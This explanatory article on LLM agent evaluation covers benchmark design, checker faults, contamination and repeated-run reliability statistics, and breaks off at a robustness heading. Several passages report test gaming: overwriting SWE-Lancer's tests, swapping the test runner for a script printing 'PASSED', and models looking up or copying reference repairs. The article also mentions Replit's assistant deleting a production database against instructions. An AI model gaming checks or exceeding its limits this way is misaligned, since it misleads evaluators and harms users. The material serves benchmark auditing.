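# Automatically generated test suites and hand-curated benchmarks for evaluating LLM agents

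## The parts of an agent evaluation, and two ways to build one

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task over several steps. It calls tools (a database query, a web search, a command on a computer) and uses what they return to choose its next call. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and operate websites. To evaluate an agent, a tester gives it a task in a controlled copy of the setting it would work in, lets it run, and checks the result. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a bare language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

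In a hand-curated benchmark, people write or select a fixed set of tasks and review each one. In a generated test suite, a program or a model produces the tasks, variations of them, or the checks on the answers, with little or no human review of each item. Both yield a score, usually the percentage of tasks passed. How well that score reflects an agent's behavior in use depends on details that are easiest to see in a single task.

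### One customer-service task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent under test handles customer service. It has 15 tools, most of them for reading and changing the shop's records, and a policy document it must follow. A second language model plays the customer.

In one task, the second model has hidden instructions to play Yusuf Rossi, zip code 19122, whose order has just arrived. Rossi wants to exchange two items in one go: the mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky full-size keyboard with RGB backlighting, Rossi will take one with no backlight. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o in the published run, starts with only the policy, the tool descriptions and an opening message that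 mentions "a couple of exchanges".

The policy requires the agent to identify the customer. The simulated Rossi declines to give an email address, so the agent finds the account by name and zip code. It fetches the order, then the list of keyboards, and learns that the ideal model is out of stock. It offers two near matches. The customer picks the one without a backlight and confirms. The agent then calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

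The customer brings up the thermostat only after that. The agent finds a suitable one at $249.01, gets the customer's approval, and calls the exchange tool again. The tool returns an error because it accepts only delivered orders, and this order no longer counts as delivered. The agent transfers the customer to a human.

The task's author had recorded the correct change to the database as a single exchange call containing both items. The scoring program compares the database that this call would produce with the one the agent left. The thermostat exchange is missing, so the agent scores zero, with no partial credit for the keyboard. The policy included a warning that the exchange tool works only once per order and an instruction to collect every item before using it. The conversation was courteous and mostly competent, but it counts as a failure, which seems fair because Rossi had asked for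 two exchanges and got one.

### The parts and their names

The *model* in this example is GPT-4o. The *harness* is the software around the model that passes it the task, runs its tool calls and manages the loop. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the shop's database. The *task* consists of the customer's instruction, the starting state of the environment and a *reference solution*, the answer or sequence of actions that the author treats as correct. The *checker* decides whether the attempt succeeded. Many papers call it a verifier, and Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a "grader". The *score* summarizes the checker's results over many tasks.

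Checkers of this sort inspect the state of the environment because an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. τ-bench also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer wanted, such as the size of a refund. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that these checks still miss some violations of the shop's policy. An agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm can pass because the final database is correct.

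Developers can also have a language model or a person grade the agent's work. Programs are cheap to run and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject a valid solution that takes an unexpected form. A model can judge qualities of free-form work, such as its tone or how well it explains something, but its verdicts vary between runs and someone has to calibrate them against human judgment. Human experts remain the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

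### τ-bench and SWE-bench

The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, all of which work like Rossi's. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which both the agent and the customer have tools. The simulated customer holds a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. In this domain, the checker tests conditions on the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Sierra, the company that developed the series, has since released *𝜏³-Bench*, which adds banking and voice tests and corrects many of the older tasks.

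*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can repair real software, and it involves no simulated user. Its tasks come from problems in 12 popular Python projects that users reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the repair, and it must edit the code to fix the problem. The checker then runs two sets of unit tests, small programs that each verify one behavior. The first set failed before the human developers' repair and passed after it, so it shows whether the edit fixed the problem. The second set passed both before and after the repair, so it shows whether the edit broke anything else. The edit must pass every test in both sets, and the model can't see the tests.

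The first experiments on SWE-bench used bare models with a few retrieved files. Developers soon built agents for the same tasks, and scores depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a 300-task subset with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and comparing two models means little if their harnesses differ.

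### From hand-written to generated

Few suites are entirely curated or entirely generated. Even for τ-bench, which is largely hand-written, code mostly written by GPT-4 generated the customers and orders. People designed the policies and wrote the tasks. For each task, they drafted the customer's instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and reworded anything ambiguous, because an ambiguous instruction could lead to two different final databases. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that agents rarely or never solved.

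SWE-bench's tasks come from records of real work. A program collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept those that developers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that turned at least one test from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, none of them written for the benchmark or individually vetted by people. OpenAI later had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each task, and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

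The telecom tasks in τ²-bench combine human and machine work differently. People refined 15 groups of small faults. Each fault has a function that causes it, a tool call that fixes it and a condition that is true once the fix has worked. A program then combines the faults into 2,285 composite tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program also confirms that the full set of fixes solves each composite task and that an incomplete set does not.

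*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes TASTE, a method for generating test tasks automatically. A program samples sequences of tool calls that a language model has judged plausible. A model then invents a customer, a request and the database records that would make each sequence the right response. An agent with partial hints tries to solve the resulting task, to show that a solution exists, and a last step makes the task harder. No person has to correct individual tasks, but TASTE still works inside environments that people helped to build, with their tools and policies.

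| How the suite arises | Example | Cost of one more task | Speed of renewal | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the tasks | τ-bench retail and airline | High: an instruction, a reference solution and many trial runs | Slow | Every task |
| People filter real records | SWE-bench Verified | Low to collect, high to review | New records keep arriving, but each batch needs reviewers | Every task kept |
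| A program combines human-made parts | τ²-bench telecom | Almost nothing once the parts exist | Fast for new combinations, slow for new kinds of fault | The parts, not each combination |
| Models write tasks and reference solutions | TASTE | Model calls | Fast | Little or none per task |

Fast renewal matters because fixed benchmarks become less useful over time. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to above 80% in a year, and a test that most agents pass no longer separates good agents from better ones. Public tasks also leak into training data, a problem known as contamination. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models had probably already seen the underlying code. Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated this problem, and their pipeline can gather issues that users report after a model's training has ended. But the pipeline is fast because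 it leaves out the people who would notice a bad task, which is a serious loss for agent tasks.

### The oracle problem

Software testers have long known how hard it can be to tell whether a program's behavior is correct for a given input, a difficulty that Barr, Harman and colleagues describe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. An *oracle* is whatever settles that question, and a checker is an oracle for agents. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can give it the input 1900, but to judge that the output "false" is correct, the tester must know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs nobody has the correct outputs on hand, and working them out takes a lot of work.

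A language model can write any number of customer requests, but something has to determine the one correct final database for each. In τ-bench, a person worked it out. SWE-bench takes its answers from the developers who fixed the bug and wrote tests for the fix. The telecom tasks and TASTE both start from the answer. In the telecom tasks, a program creates the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode, so the fix is already known. TASTE starts with a sequence of tool calls and can run it to get the expected database. This avoids much of the problem, but there is still a risk that the expected database, though certain to follow from the tool calls, doesn't match what the invented customer asked for.

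Language models can also supply the oracle, by writing the checks or judging the result. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of such oracles for ordinary software and found that just over half reached their verdicts without a specification. They advise asking what one would point to in defending a verdict. A check based on a written refund policy can look identical to one based on a model's guess about how refunds usually work. The review excludes tests of language models themselves, but the same question applies to agent checkers.

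### Validity, coverage and reliability

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a test can mislead. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Some airline tasks in τ-bench request a change that the rules forbid, so the correct database is the unchanged one, and an agent that does nothing passes without reading the rules. A task can also be impossible for an agent that has the ability. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a corrected set of the same tasks, leaves out requests that mention past dates and that no agent could carry out.

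*Outcome validity* means that the checker returns a pass if and only if the agent did the task. In SWE-bench, a code edit can pass every unit test for a task and still fail on a case that the tests omit. The task itself may be sound, but its checker needs better tests.

*Coverage* is how much of the space of possible or actual tasks a suite samples. A retail suite made up entirely of returns would not test address changes, even if every item were valid. Keren and colleagues measure coverage by the variety of tool sequences in the reference solutions. This variety can be counted, but a suite with many different tool sequences may not match the mix of requests that real customers make.

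*Reliability* is a property of the agent, whereas validity and coverage are properties of the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A consistent agent handles the same refund the same way each time. A robust agent copes when the customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A predictable agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, and a safe agent, in the narrow sense used here, does limited harm when it fails. Mohammadi and colleagues instead count consistency and robustness as reliability and treat safety separately.

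None of the four can be inferred from an average success rate. Two agents could each pass half of their attempts in a retail suite, one by handling every exchange correctly and failing every refund, and the other by succeeding about half the time on any request, with no pattern. A shop could use the first agent for exchanges and leave refunds to its staff, but it would have to check everything the second agent did. With a single attempt per task, the two get the same score, and only repeated attempts at the same tasks tell them apart. The average also doesn't reflect how serious a failure is. An agent that formats a reply badly and an agent that deletes the customer's records have each failed one task. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case of the more serious kind, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

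## How hand-curated benchmarks misstate what agents can do

Since 2024, auditors have found faults in a large share of the tasks in several of the best-known hand-curated benchmarks, even though people review these tasks. Some faults inflate the score by letting an agent pass without doing the work, while others lower it by failing an agent that did the work. Many benchmarks have both kinds, so a reader usually can't correct a score just by adjusting it up or down.

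### Passing without doing the task

Zhu and colleagues turned task validity and outcome validity into a list of questions, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The questions include whether the agent can access the answers, whether the checker accepts every correct final state, and whether agents keep failing easy tasks in trial runs, a sign that those tasks are impossible. In 2025 they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. The team then ran experiments to measure the effect of some of the flaws.

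In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the user asks for something forbidden, and an agent can pass by doing nothing. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore scores higher than one built on GPT-4o, which scores 35%. So a score of 35% on these tasks doesn't mean that an agent can handle a third of an airline's requests. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this weakness. A few other tasks check only whether the agent's messages contain certain text from the database, so an agent that pastes the whole database into the chat passes those too.

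KernelBench tests how well models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Its checker runs each kernel on random inputs and compares the output with a reference program's. The inputs vary in their values but never in their shape or memory layout, so kernels that would break on other shapes still pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstates the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They estimate that WebArena, which tests agents on websites, overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. WebArena's checker accepts any reply that contains the right answer, regardless of what else is in it, and a language model that grades some tasks accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A". SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, keeps its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite the files without the password and score 100% by swapping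 in a trivial test.

OSWorld, a test of computer use, understates what agents can do. Some of its browser tasks run on live websites, and the checker looks for particular elements on the page. The tasks may have been sound when someone reviewed them, but the sites changed after the benchmark came out. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and lowered the score of the best open-source agent in that section by 28 points.

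The 38% and 100% figures are scores that a contrived agent could get, and they don't show that any real agent's score was wrong by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are more worrying because they measure errors in the results of real systems.

### Errors in τ-bench's answer key

τ-bench passes a do-nothing agent on some tasks, but it has also failed agents that did the work correctly, because some of its reference solutions were wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and listed corrections to the reference solutions of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, the reference solution sends a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows that only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. In a retail task, the reference solution exchanges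 an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. τ-bench compares the agent's final database with the one the reference solution produces, so an agent that follows the policy fails these tasks.

The reviewers also found that 31 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions left out something the checker depended on. One customer has two credit cards on file and asks to pay with "the credit card", but the checker accepts only one of them.

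Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors capped scores at roughly 70% in the airline set and 92% in the retail set. At a 70% cap, a correct agent would fail about 15 airline tasks, fewer than the 24 whose answer keys they corrected. Some of those 24 errors probably never lowered a good agent's score, because the corrections only delete a search from the reference solution or allow the same calls in another order, and neither change should affect a checker that compares final databases.

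The corrections still changed the scores a great deal. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 goes from last to first on the airline tasks when the test is corrected. With so few tasks, the original gaps of a few points could be due to chance, but an airline that picked its model from the original scores in the first column would have ruled out GPT-5.

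Princeton University's researchers dropped the 24 faulty tasks instead of repairing them. In Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the best of 13 agents scores 58.8% on all 50 tasks. The best score on the 26 tasks in the clean version is 83.1%. Both dropping and repairing tasks may inflate scores a little, because dropping faulty tasks can also remove some of the hard ones, and repairing a task with fuller instructions makes it easier as well as fairer.

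### Two reviews of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was reviewed more thoroughly than most benchmarks. In 2024, OpenAI had three reviewers check each task for a problem description that was too vague and for tests that might reject valid solutions, rating the severity of each problem from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer found a severe problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks they reviewed.

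One task on OpenAI's list of bad examples came from a user's report that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the model was not given. With the best open-source harness, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the filtered one. Agents' scores also rose within individual difficulty levels, which suggests that the filter removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

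Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault for the remaining failures, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of how the original developers had written the repair. In 18.8%, they tested features that the description didn't mention.

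One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, is to make type hints appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description, so they crash on a correct solution that doesn't use that name. The description of another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, covers only one of three problems that the original developers fixed together, but the tests cover all three.

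The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark, and its page on SWE-bench Verified now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models judge all 500 tasks, and both models agreed that the tests were too strict in 23% of them. The 30 best public submissions solved 31% of those tasks on average and 88% of the rest.

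Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches (code edits) that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. Counting them as solutions would raise the top submissions' scores by up to 12 points, but that is probably too generous, because looser tests seem to let some wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed the looser versions.

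SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests, which inflate scores. The 2024 reviewers answered a specific question about strict tests but could report weak ones only in a free-text field. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct patch, and they report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. Aggarwal and Hu cite a later project, SWE-ABS, whose additional tests reject about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions. At that rate, a submission that scores 75% would lose 15 points, while fixing the strict tests would add at most 12. But the additional tests may themselves be too strict, so these figures don't show whether the top scores on SWE-bench Verified are too high or too low.

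### Contamination

Contamination raises a score without a matching rise in ability. OpenAI first noticed it in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that this parameter was added around Django 4.1.

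OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with 15 turns to try different approaches. From a snippet of a task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the original repair, including the exact condition the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its solution from only the task's ID. So the training data for all three models included at least some of the benchmark.

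OpenAI also found signs that models do better on problems they have seen, but it didn't estimate by how many points. A model may remember some repairs and work out others. The effect is likely to be largest where the tests are too strict. A model that remembers the function's name from the pylint repair can pass that task, which a skilled engineer who has never seen the repair would probably fail. As scores rise, tasks with overly strict tests make up more of those left to solve, and a gain of a few points may come from memory alone. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

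### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from larger changes to 11 projects in several programming languages. Each of its 731 public tasks includes a list of requirements written by people, so agents should not have to guess at requirements as they did on SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale Labs, the best model solved 23.3% of tasks when the benchmark came out, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

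The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of Claude. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the agent must let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task has a test that is wrong. It checks whether 3 is "not one of" the values 5, 3.14159 and 4, and the answer it requires is "false", so an agent that implements the feature correctly fails.

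In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published its own audit, which VentureBeat covered in *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge the results. Based on those judgments, the benchmark's checker was wrong in about a third of cases, rejecting correct work in 24% and accepting wrong work in 8.5%. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and no human reviewed the verdicts, so this audit alone isn't enough to establish these rates.

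Datacurve also found that the tasks' software containers held each project's full version history, including the correct repair. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never looked up the repair, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did so in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed. These lookups accounted for about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and about 25% of Opus 4.6's.

OpenAI reported its own audit that summer in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

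By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests account for part of this, since an incomplete fix can pass them. Lucky guesses and memorized or looked-up answers could explain the rest.

In October 2026, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. This figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because in 223 of the repaired tasks the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for instance to run fewer unrelated tests. A more informative count is the 141 tasks whose tests required something that the instructions never stated. Aggarwal and Hu's judges, who looked only for over-strict tests, objected to 35% of the original tasks.

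The V2 team also cut off internet access. With access to GitHub, one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the team blocked the site, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 points on a benchmark of this size. The team also moved grading to a fresh container, because an agent could replace the program that runs the tests with a script that prints "PASSED".

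These faults also appear in tasks written specifically for a benchmark, not only in those that borrow tests developers wrote for another purpose. Datacurve's staff wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch and reviewed them, but *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of its 113 prompts as underspecified. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found many errors in a subset of it.

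### Saturation

SWE-Bench Pro V2 was almost solved on the day it appeared. Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of its 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 99.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Dan and colleagues also offer a harder subset of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. The same two models differ by about six points on this subset, which is only three tasks.

Saturation of this kind understates the ability of the better of two agents and makes faulty tasks matter more. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they account for one in six failures by an agent that scores 40%, but two in three by an agent that scores 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's judges objected to 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved. A plateau at 80% can therefore be mistaken for the limit of agents' abilities when it is mostly due to faulty tasks.

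Repairing tasks can also make them less realistic. Most of V2's changes to instructions add something the tests had required all along, such as an exact value or the order of a list. These additions are fair to the agent, but they remove the work of finding out what the user wants, which is a large part of many real jobs. VentureBeat reports that the original SWE-bench Pro prompts already averaged 4,614 characters, more than twice the length of DeepSWE's, although the tasks required much smaller code changes. A score of 99.4% shows that an agent can carry out detailed instructions in familiar kinds of projects, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a two-line bug report.

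### Tuning an agent to a public test

A developer who can see the test tasks can tailor an agent to them, on purpose or by accident. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues warned about this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), when many agent benchmarks had no held-out tasks (tasks that agent developers never see). One of their examples was STeP, then a leading agent on WebArena. Its developers gave it rules for particular kinds of task, including one for reaching a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This rule works on the test site but may fail on a site with a different address scheme.

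Building knowledge of a benchmark's tasks into an agent's harness makes the agent look more capable than it is, as contamination of the model does. Anyone can find this by reading the code, if it is public. It is harder to tell when a developer has tried twenty versions of a prompt and kept the one with the best score. Some of that gain will be luck on those particular tasks. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the held-out tasks should match how general the developer claims the agent is. If it is supposed to work on any website, the test needs websites that its developers haven't seen.

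### What curation does well

Outsiders found most of these faults because they could read the tasks. *SABER*, a paper from Amazon, corrected a benchmark that another company had published, and one person with a language model found errors in SWE-bench Pro within a day of OpenAI recommending it. Other researchers can use such findings at once. *One to More, More to One* (2026) leaves out 113 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks because of published audits and lists the reason for each exclusion. A company that tests its agents on private tasks may have just as many errors in them and never hear about it.

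Expert judgment was also fairly reliable in the audits, even though earlier experts had let the faults through. Automated tools did much of the searching, but they raised false alarms and missed some faults. Twenty-three engineers reviewed the 200 tasks flagged by the last automated audits of SWE-bench Pro and rejected the complaints about 45 of them. In OpenAI's audit, the human reviewers named weak tests as the most common issue, in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents found them in only 4.1%. The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro spent only 404 hours on it, a little over half an hour for each task in the original set.

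A fixed set of tasks also lets researchers compare agents over several years. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the best models had reached 80.9% by early 2026. Strict tests can't explain that rise, because both scores come from the same tests. Contamination could explain some of it, since later models have had more chance to train on the answers.

Even when a benchmark's tasks are fixed, scores are comparable only if the rest of the test stays the same. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5's result on 477 of the 500 tasks and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because some tasks wouldn't run reliably on their systems. When Epoch AI upgraded its own harness in February 2026, scores rose so much that its main chart now leaves out the earlier results.

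When a benchmark is public, people can correct its errors, but its answers can also end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI now favors tasks that experts write in private, as in its GDPval benchmark, where trained reviewers grade the work. This approach costs more and makes leaks less likely, but outsiders can't check the private tasks for errors.

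## Repeated runs and the statistics of reliability

Agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a benchmark that runs each task only once shows little about reliability, even if its tasks and checkers are sound. Repeated runs require only more computing time, not new tasks or reviewers.

### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve setups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The setups combined three open models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Within each setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer runs a benchmark once before and once after changing an agent, a two-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the change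 helped.

At a temperature of zero, a model should write the same thing every time, but the scores varied just as much. Rounding differences inside the servers can change a word, and every later step depends on the words before it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the web framework Django. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments) and then differed by a phrase. In one run, the model searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

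Running each agent more times makes smaller improvements detectable. With the variation typical of these experiments, a tester needs about two runs of each agent to detect a five-point improvement, nine to detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. These numbers assume the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

### pass@k and pass^k

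Repeated runs also show how an agent's successes are spread over the tasks. Two measures summarize this. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

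For a task run n times, pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, and pass@k is the share that contain at least one success. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs and k is 2. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

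*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the true pass^4 is 13%, but this method gives 23% on average with five runs. The formula above is correct on average.

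Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where they can use unit tests to select an attempt that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because customer service has no equivalent test, and an agent handling a customer's refund gets only one attempt.

Two agents with the same average success rate can score differently on these measures. For example, two hypothetical agents might both succeed in 60% of their attempts on a set of ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four, while Agent B solves each task 60% of the time.

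| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass^4 | 60% | 13% |
| pass@4 | 60% | 97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task, and average this over tasks to get the benchmark score. Consistency on a task is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. An agent that fails every run of every task scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

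Agent B is the better choice if a trustworthy checker can pick the good attempt out of four. Otherwise Agent A is safer, because staff can take over the four tasks it never solves.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview (unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark) averaged 34.4% with one harness, and its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 15.5%. If it behaved like Agent A, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it behaved like Agent B, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 below 1%. So it solves some tasks dependably and never solves others, and for a large group in between the result depends on luck.

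Outcome consistency is also biased upward when there are few runs. Agent B's true value is 0.04, but it would score about 0.23 on average with five runs and 0.36 with three. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if both agents had the same number of runs.

All of these averages can hide changes on individual tasks. When Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training, its average on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those declines were probably noise, since only 46 of the 97 changes in either direction were too large to attribute to chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing repeated runs task by task, with paired statistical tests.

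### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues carried out the broadest of these studies of repeated runs. They divided their four dimensions of reliability into twelve measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Action mix | Similarity between runs in the types of action the agent uses |
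| | Action order | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with renamed fields and changed formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
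| | Discrimination | How often a successful attempt has a higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Safety is excluded because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a good average.

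The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks factual questions that require web browsing, files and code. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, and a program injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2 per call. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged the safety violations.

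Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behavior easier than GAIA's open web does.

#### Consistency

Outcome consistency was low on both benchmarks, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models can approach a task in more ways, some of which fail. Some models were also more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they failed those questions every time.

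Agents tended to use the same types of action in each run but in a different order. But Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that the order was more stable than the details. In the study's tool-calling tasks, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments that agents passed to them. The arguments matter in practice because two runs can call the same refund tool but refund different amounts.

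#### Robustness

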